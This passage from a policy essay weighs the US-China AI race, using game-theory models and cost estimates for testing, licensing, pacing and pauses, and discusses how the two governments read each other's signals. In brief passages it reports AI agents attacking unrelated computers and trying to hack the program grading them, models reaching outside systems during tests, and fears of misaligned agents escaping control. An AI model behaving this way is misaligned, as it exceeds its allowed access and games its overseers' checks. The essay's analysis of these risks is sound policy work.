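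Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on how haste affects safety research. A test that finds a dangerous model achieves little if competition keeps the developer from delaying that model's release. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that better models speed up safety research too, because researchers can both study them and use them to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may help with technical problems, but don't expect work on laws and treaties to speed up as much.

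They then revise the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing. They lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner's advantage may be small or brief. Racing alone is then worth exactly as much as joint restraint, so racing is no longer better in every case. But this depends on an exact tie, and if racing alone were worth 3.1, each country would again do better by racing whatever its rival did. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

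Rendall and colleagues warn that China could overtake the United States, that the race could lead to war, and that people could lose control of AI altogether.

The first counts against racing only if racing speeds up China's programme more than America's, since China could also overtake an American programme that slowed down. Rendall and colleagues think that Beijing does not yet appear set on building superintelligence but might be if Washington provoked it. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful chips to China. In an essay on the race for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz likewise found that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in particular uses of AI as of early 2025. However, Chinese companies can race without an order from their government, as American companies do, and Alibaba's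 chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

In the formula for preventive attacks, the danger of war depends on what Chinese leaders expect to lose. The danger of losing control of AI depends on whether advanced AI could develop goals its makers did not intend, and whether racing makes this harder to prevent. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. In 2026, AI models accessed outside systems during tests. These facts don't prove that a far more capable system would escape control, but together they make the possibility hard to dismiss.

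### Whether a rival would be worse

Supporters of racing answer that if the United States holds back, China will build the same system, run the same risks and use it for worse ends. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. In the simplified model above, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent whether one country races or both do. On that assumption, a country that joins a race its rival has already begun adds no danger and gains an even chance of winning.

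A second developer in the race adds danger if competition makes the first less careful, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A Chinese developer with no American competitor could spend as long as it liked on safety. It might neglect safety anyway, but if an American company were weeks behind, it would have a reason to cut that work short.

Better values also matter only if people keep control. If there were an 80 per cent chance of losing control, the winner's values would matter only in the other 20 per cent of cases. Disgust at a rival's values counts as enmity in the formula. The worse each government thinks the other's victory would be, the more risk it will take to prevent it. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, put human survival first when he discussed the danger to the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to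 risk ending mankind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add that if autocracies mind accidents less than democracies do, a democracy will take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. An American belief that Chinese developers are careless can therefore make American developers less careful, whether or not the belief is true.

### What American developers have done

Some evidence suggests that competition has already reduced care, though most of it concerns competition between companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, so shorter tests weren't necessarily worse.

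The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company attached conditions, including a public announcement and a finding that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the policy reflects the mechanism in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which one developer's carelessness gives another a reason to lower its own standards.

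Since 2023, Anthropic had promised not to train models that its safety measures couldn't handle. According to Time magazine, it withdrew that promise in February 2026, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. It would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The formula similarly predicts that a company will take extra care only when it has a lead to give up.

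Two months later, Anthropic did take extra care by limiting access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders. This is probably the best real example of a developer using a lead to be careful. But Anthropic delayed only the model's wide release and kept developing stronger models.

An earlier case shows that a company may not keep a safety promise when it needs the compute for something else. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the company had never kept the pledge. Competition and internal disputes may both have contributed.

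### How Chinese laboratories compare

In the available comparisons, Chinese developers are behind American ones on safety. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When CAISI tested models with overtly malicious requests, using a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about CBRN weapons far more often than leading American models.

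These figures give qualified support to the claim that a Chinese victory would be riskier. Anthropic competes with these labs and chose which findings to present. A lab may also run tests without publishing them. And compliance with malicious requests measures protection against misuse, so a lab could do badly on it and still do well at preventing a model from escaping its makers' control.

In the models, the follower takes less care than the leader when the two are hostile, which may explain the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when capabilities are known and the better score always wins, the follower's safety level is the leader's multiplied by 1 − e, where e is enmity. With enmity of 0.5, the follower takes half as much care as the leader, and with full enmity it takes none. If Chinese labs are careless because they are behind and fear losing, better relations should make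 them more careful. If they are careless because neither customers nor the government demands safety tests, better relations alone would change little, and pressure from Beijing would matter more.

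## How much of the lead safety measures would cost

People who make the race argument say that safety rules would slow American developers down and let China catch up. They rarely say by how much. The cost of a rule can be put in the same unit as the lead:

months of lead lost = slowdown × months the rule is in force

A rule that slows American progress by 2 per cent for 24 months shortens the American lead by about half a month (0.02 × 24 = 0.48), if Chinese progress continues as before. How much that matters depends on the size of the lead.

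| Slowdown for 24 months | Months lost | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 80% | 34% | 20% |
| 25% | 6 | all of it | 86% | 50% |
| 50% | 12 | all of it | all of it | all of it |

Researchers' estimates of the US lead differ by several months, so they could not detect a loss of half a month. A 25 per cent slowdown would have a more noticeable effect.

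### What testing and disclosure cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the main American proposals: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by Dean Ball. All three focus on the biggest developers, which would have to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether their models could hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could.

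Alexander estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of two non-profits that already run similar ones, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most a thousandth of the training cost. People who worked at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent of training costs for everything. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he thought safety campaigners would ask for next.

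That gives a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent. Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, so the rules would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times. He also assumed that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. On that scale, a 2 per cent rise in costs sets American developers back by three to six days. This is much less than half a month because developers multiply their compute every year, so growing it by 2 per cent takes only a few days.

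The estimate has weak points. The training cost was a forecast, and if a model cost $2.5 billion to train, the same tests would take 1 per cent of the budget. The allowance for everything else is based on informal conversations, and the allowance for future rules is a guess. Delay is hard to express as a share of training costs, since a month's wait before release is the same length whatever the model cost.

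A later figure supports Alexander. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, which is eight times what Alexander allowed for testing but still less than 1 per cent of a $25 billion training run.

Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is ten times too low and that there will be ten such rules. The rules would then double the cost of training, which on his scale would shorten the lead by about four to seven months. That could decide a close race, but the rules would have to be far more burdensome than any of the three bills.

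Selling chips to China would shorten the American lead more than safety measures would. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that allowing the sale of advanced Nvidia chips would reduce the American advantage in new compute from 10 to 30 times as much as China to about twice as much. On his scale, going from ten times to twice would shorten the lead by about 8 to 17 months. He points out that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed safety rules because of the race with China while working to loosen export controls.

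Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle.

### Delay, lawsuits and rules that grow

Alexander's estimate covers rules for companies that build frontier models. He thinks rules for the people who use AI can do more harm, and gives Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as an example. As he describes the act, a school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions has to check every year whether the system discriminates, notify everyone affected and let them appeal. A developer with billions of dollars can hire lawyers to deal with such a law, but a small clinic may decide not to use AI at all.

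Badly written safety rules would slow American adoption of AI, which the lead between models doesn't measure. This may be where such rules would hurt the United States most, because China is probably already ahead in automating factories and ports.

Differing state laws add to the uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with it to protect a company from lawsuits. Both provisions put pressure on careless developers, but they also leave companies with several sets of rules and no certainty that following them is enough. If the states require much the same tests and reports, a developer can reuse most of its work, and complying with ten laws will take far less than ten times the effort of complying with one. Conflicting requirements would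 take more effort.

The American Conservative objects that only rich, established companies can afford such measures, and that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel. Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. Tests costing $25 million would add 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 25% to the cost of a $100 million one. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller developers, as the bills Alexander examined largely do. The cartel objection is stronger against agreements between leading companies to limit how fast they improve their models.

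Opponents also fear that cheap rules will lead to expensive ones. Alexander concedes that activists usually start with small requests. But he argues that governments overreact after disasters, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a modest rule that prevents a disaster may also prevent a much harsher rule. He thinks testing would be worth 1 per cent of training costs if it halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe.

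### The options from cheapest to most expensive

The table ranks the main options by how much of the lead each could use up if China didn't change its pace in response. The figures for disclosure and testing are based on Alexander's estimate, and the rest on how each measure works.

| Measure | What it slows | Lead lost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | Very little | Days to half a month |
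| White House Accord | Very little, unless auditors find problems | Days to half a month |
| Licensing | Release or training, while officials decide | One to several months |
| Pacing | Improvement in the models | Up to the whole lead |
| Unilateral pause | All new American frontier models | One month for each month of the pause |
| Mutual pause | New frontier models in both countries | None, if both comply |

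The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, belongs near the top. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

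- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

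None of this requires a developer to wait a set time before releasing a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use.

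The accord still weakens the claim that companies in a race can't do safety work without falling behind. Six companies with strong reason to worry about their competitors, and a president who opposes new rules, accepted outside audits as compatible with staying ahead. Turning the four layers into law would add little burden for companies that keep their promises and would mainly affect any that don't.

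Under licensing, a developer would need the government's permission to train or release a model. How much of the lead this would use up depends on whether developers can keep working while officials decide. Suppose a review takes two months. If developers can work on the next model in the meantime, every model comes out two months late, but the delays don't add up. If they need a licence before each training run and their chips stand idle until it arrives, they would lose six months over three runs in two years. Slow reviews by an understaffed agency could therefore make the same law use up several times as much of the lead, and CAISI already has little money for testing.

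### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower improvement in the models themselves, a more ambitious measure than testing. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had started to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take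 over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which he says don't have to happen strictly in order. First, developers would give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access to their offices and systems, much like an employee's, to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need the government's help, since competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full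 pause.

Amodei says developers in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a condition that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls "the China clause". If they slow down more, he warns, those projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He would therefore keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and do more to stop theft and distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

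Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, but the lead is probably about six to eight months. Even if American companies used all of it, they would be about four to six months short of a year. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down as well.

In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he imagined having a two-year lead and spending six months of it on safety. The same share of today's lead, a quarter, would be less than two months, which is enough time to test a model properly but not to solve alignment.

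In November he followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Objections to the plan

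Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A few days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

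Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and his condition is meant to prevent one. The administration could reply that nobody can slow down by exactly the right amount, which is a serious problem because estimates of the lead differ so much. If American companies slowed down by seven months when their lead was only four, they would be three months behind before they noticed. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he prefers pacing to a pause. A cautious government would use only part of the lead and stop slowing down when Chinese models got close.

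But the administration has not tried to protect every month of America's lead. It has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, and Alexander calculates that large sales would shorten the lead far more than any testing law would.

Other critics find the plan too loose. Mowshowitz supports most of it but sees little in it that would make companies act on a bad test result, and he expects that developers could satisfy the law with risk reports that reveal little. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another that it takes more seriously. He adds that the promised evaluators have not received the same access as employees, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, which would leave more time for safety.

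Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. This objection is a good reason for Congress to set the pace instead of the companies, but it doesn't show that the pace Amodei suggests is too fast or too slow.

The New Indian Express says it is contradictory to ask the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a game-theory model in which a rival races while the leader pauses. The rival stops if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it loses its chips. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could provoke a preventive attack.

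The two aims are arithmetically compatible. If export controls added six months to the lead and American developers used those six months for safety, China would be no further behind than before. But Chinese leaders would have to believe, without being able to check, that the Americans would use the time that way. The more the plan depends on holding China back, the less likely China is to cooperate in the last step, and Amodei needs that cooperation to get his year or two.

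### When slowing the leader slows the follower

All the figures so far assume that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges that assumption. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. The labs distil American models, adopt methods that American labs have already tested at great expense, and buy training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale.

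ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. The estimate relies on work by IFP, which found that the top American labs have access to about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half.

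A slower leader gives its followers less to copy. Let k be the fraction of an American slowdown that Chinese developers also suffer. Then:

months of lead lost = slowdown × (1 − k) × months in force

A 25 per cent slowdown for two years shortens the lead by six months if k is 0, by three months if k is a half, and not at all if k is 1. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that k is well above zero, but they can't be used to calculate its value because they measure how far copying has brought China rather than how fast it would move alone.

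The effect also depends on what American companies slow down. If they finish a model and hold it back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese labs wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. But American hospitals, armed forces and software companies would wait too, and the country would lose some of the benefit of being ahead. Giving selected defenders early access, as Project Glasswing does, would reduce that loss.

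Limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would reduce the lead more, because they slow the American labs themselves. But if a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Labs that gave up half their compute would still keep more than half of a seven-month lead.

For k to be high, Chinese labs must depend on American work that they can't replace, and all the leading American companies must slow down together. If Anthropic holds back a model while OpenAI releases one, Chinese labs can learn from OpenAI's. Chinese labs must also be unable to steal the unreleased models. And they must still be behind, because a lab that had caught up would have nothing left to copy and could keep going at whatever speed its own chips and researchers allowed.

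Better protection against copying would lower k. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious requests may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around these measures. If the defences hold, Chinese labs should fall further behind, but they would also slow down less when American labs do, so an American slowdown would shorten the lead by nearly the full length of the slowdown.

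The same reasoning applies to acceleration. As Mowshowitz observes in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a fast follower speeds up when the leader does, so going faster doesn't necessarily widen the lead. To the extent that Chinese progress comes from copying, releasing a model sooner means China has a similar one sooner.

### A pause by one country or by two

If American labs stopped improving their models, Chinese labs could keep learning from the models already released, but after that they would have to make further progress on their own. By ChinaTalk's figures, they would probably catch up in 7 to 14 months, or sooner if AI sped up their research. The US might therefore keep its lead through a unilateral pause of three months, but would almost certainly lose it in a pause of 18 months.

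Hardly anyone in the debate proposes a unilateral pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander parodies an opponent who hears each call for a mutual pause as a call for a unilateral one. Even Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme organisation in the field, mainly wants an international treaty that China would sign. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the US and China to start by discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

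A mutual pause doesn't reduce the lead if both countries comply. If one cheats, the other loses as many months as it takes to detect the cheating, so the size of the loss depends on verification. The New Indian Express points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions, so inspectors would need access to the chips or the buildings. Alexander thinks they could monitor data centres less intrusively than they have monitored nuclear sites, but both governments would have to let them in.

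Any long slowdown would also delay benefits that have nothing to do with China. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of IFP mention new cures and abundant robotic labour. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his forecast a year's delay would lead to a great many deaths. Fist and Khan recommend preparing now for a slowdown that may prove necessary, and choosing measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

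### What removing rules would gain

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, concludes that deregulating AI gives countries neither a lasting lead nor faster innovation, and makes them less secure when its supporters promise more security. He accepts that countries compete over AI, but disputes the race argument's assumption that a country gains something valuable by going without safety rules.

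Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. These figures probably exaggerate how much the lead shrank, since public tests understate the gap and China has remained several months behind on most measures. But Abiri is right that a burst of speed gives no lasting advantage over a rival who can copy the result.

His case on innovation is less direct. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. One review found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Carmakers had years to adapt to new emission standards, however, whereas a delay of a few months can use up the whole American lead in AI. The comparison therefore supports only rules that are clear and known in advance.

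Abiri's strongest argument is about security. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually to leave people with AI systems they can't control. He calls this mutually assured deregulation because a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead endangers other countries as well as itself.

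This applies most strongly to safeguards that don't slow AI developers at all. One of his examples is the screening of DNA orders, and abolishing it would not bring the next American model any sooner.

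## How adversaries read American signals

China's response to an American slowdown or acceleration depends partly on what its leaders think the United States wants. They have to infer this from chip rules, speeches, military plans and summit agreements, many of which Washington aims at American voters rather than at Beijing. American officials have to interpret Chinese behaviour in the same way.

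### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how two countries that only want to be safe can frighten each other into an arms race. One buys missiles because it fears an invasion. Its neighbour can't be sure what the missiles are for and buys some too, so both countries have spent money and are less safe than before.

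Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look like weapons for defence. A country can't invade its neighbour with a fortress, so building one doesn't alarm the neighbour. AI is much harder to classify as offensive or defensive, because the same model that finds flaws for Mozilla to repair can find flaws in Chinese networks for the NSA to exploit. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two of them may disagree about which is stronger.

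Jervis also argued that leaders tend to assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. They then see a rival's countermeasures as aggression, because they can't imagine that the rival is afraid of them.

But some states do want to expand, and reassuring them may encourage them to attack. Threatening a frightened state makes it arm, so a government needs to know which kind it faces.

### Why costly signals persuade

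Talk alone seldom shows whether a state is peaceful, because a state that plans to dominate its neighbours and one that wants to be left alone will both say they want peace. A costly signal is an act or statement that would be damaging for a state to make, or to go back on, if it did not mean it.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) described two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added instalment costs, which a state commits itself to paying later, and reducible costs, which it pays at once but can partly recover. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs sometimes did so even when it was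 low.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A government could tie its hands by publicly promising to test its military AI, or sink costs by building testing centres. It could take on instalment costs, which continue over time, by letting others keep track of the chips in its data centres. The paper warns that openness can conflict with privacy and security, and that a signal may confuse some recipients.

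Reassuring an adversary usually takes a greater sacrifice than threatening one, because a country that wants to look harmless generally has to give up something useful, such as secrecy or a weapon, even if it is sincere. A country that is ready to fight loses little by mobilising, since it would need the troops anyway.

The effect of a signal on a rival's opinion can be calculated with Bayes' rule:

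new odds of hostility = old odds × (chance that a hostile state would do this ÷ chance that a peaceful state would)

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States is hostile, which makes the odds 40 to 60. If it then sees an act that a hostile state is twice as likely to take as one that isn't hostile, the odds become 80 to 60, or a 57 per cent chance. A statement that both kinds of state are equally likely to make leaves the estimate at 40 per cent.

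| How much likelier the act is from a hostile state | Rival starts at 10% | Rival starts at 40% | Rival starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 5% | 25% | 54% |
| Equally likely | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Twice as likely | 18% | 57% | 82% |
| Four times as likely | 31% | 73% | 90% |

A rival that starts out 70 per cent sure that the United States is hostile can still think hostility more likely than not after a reassuring act. How far the act changes the rival's view depends on how much more likely it thinks a peaceful state is to act that way than a hostile one. American officials may think a peaceful state would obviously restrict chip sales, while Chinese officials think only a hostile one would.

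### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. That October the Obama administration published two reports on AI policy and research. DeepMind was showing off its research and the White House was addressing American agencies and scientists, so neither was sending a message to Beijing.

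Nine months later, China's State Council issued its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and says the main developed countries treat it as a way to strengthen their economies and security. Because the plan instructed Chinese ministries and provinces, it is better evidence of what leaders thought than a speech to foreigners would be.

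The evidence that AlphaGo influenced Beijing is weaker. The New York Times reported in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government compared the match to a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. But Beijing had already included AI in an industrial programme in 2015, so the match and the American reports probably increased ambitions it already had.

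AlphaGo changed Chinese estimates of what AI could do, and that was apparently enough to help start a national programme, even though AlphaGo revealed nothing about American intentions. A country's technology can therefore alarm a rival even if the country says nothing hostile.

### The 2022 chip controls

The Biden administration aimed its October 2022 export controls at China and presented them as a narrow measure to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. Three weeks earlier, however, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. A Chinese official who read both statements could reasonably conclude that the target was China's whole technology industry.

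The controls were also a credible signal, because American companies lost a large market. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review, puts the cost to the chip industry in the United States and allied countries at hundreds of billions of dollars. A government with only mild worries would hardly have accepted that loss. But one that feared Chinese weapons might have, so the controls don't prove that Washington wanted to keep China down.

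Xi Jinping evidently believed that the United States was trying to contain China. In March 2023 he told Chinese political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He was speaking to a domestic audience, but he had seldom named the United States in such criticism before. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, that China needed self-reliance in AI, including its own advanced chips and basic software.

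This is good evidence of how China's leader read the controls, but weaker evidence that they caused the push for self-reliance. Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei from 2019, and the five-year plan of March 2021 already made technological self-reliance a national priority. Beijing was already suspicious of American intentions by 2022, and the controls confirmed its suspicions.

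China's motives for retaliating are just as hard to work out. Triolo counts its restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, as a response to the chip controls. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the rare earth controls of 2025 as a response to American tariffs. Beijing could have been responding to both.

### Talk of winning, and chips for sale

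The Trump administration gives up nothing by talking about winning the race and achieving "global dominance", and American politicians who want very different policies towards China use the same language. Such talk should therefore hardly change Beijing's estimate under the formula.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that if American leaders present AI as a means of military supremacy, or of stirring up dissent in China, the Communist Party may see it as a threat to its survival. The Party might then neglect safety, merge China's AI companies into a national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. In April 2025, they did not think Beijing saw AI that way yet.

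The phrase most likely to alarm the Chinese Communist Party came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In a 2024 essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Xi has often warned his party against sharing its fate. It is not known whether Chinese leaders noticed the remark.

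China answered the American action plan of July 2025. Three days after it came out, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. His speech was meant for foreign governments, especially those of poorer countries, and shows how China wanted to look. The State Council's plan the following month, which Chinese officials have to carry out, was about adopting AI in industry and public services. If American talk of dominance had convinced Chinese leaders that they faced an emergency, that plan would have been a natural place to respond.

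In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The sales should have lowered Beijing's estimate of American hostility, because a state determined to cripple China's AI industry would be unlikely to supply it.

Beijing had reason to suspect bad intent even when Washington made a concession on chip exports. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim of selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

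Sales that Washington can stop at any time are also a weak commitment. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### The September summit in Washington

Xi came to the White House on 24 September 2026, two days after Trump rejected global rules for AI at the United Nations. At the welcoming ceremony, Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he also wanted the two countries to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. He was presumably objecting politely to the chip controls.

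Xi was speaking to his American hosts and the foreign press. A Chinese government worried about AI would say such things, but so would one that was behind and wanted the United States to slow down. Trump chose the second interpretation. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said on 26 September, according to CBS News. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he didn't want to open up American AI to China.

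On the same weekend, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

Trump's refusal to slow AI development is compatible with his agreement to the channel, since a country can develop AI quickly and still want a way to explain that an incident was an accident. But Beijing can learn little about American intentions from either, because almost any American president would promise to stay ahead, and even a hostile one would want to avoid an accidental war.

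Using the channel could send a credible signal, because a government that reports its own escaped AI agent admits a failure and may reveal what the agent can do. Past crisis channels set a discouraging precedent. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told CBS News that the working-level and military talks suggested an effort to make the stability between the two leaders last. He too was speaking to a foreign audience, but the two governments had at least scheduled meetings that outsiders could check. The summit did not change the pace of either programme. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* notes that neither government had shown any intention of slowing down, and that Beijing saw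 little reason to while it was behind.

### The oral understanding in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A real exchange would have a downside for both countries, because a country's tests reveal which abilities it worries about and how well it can detect them.

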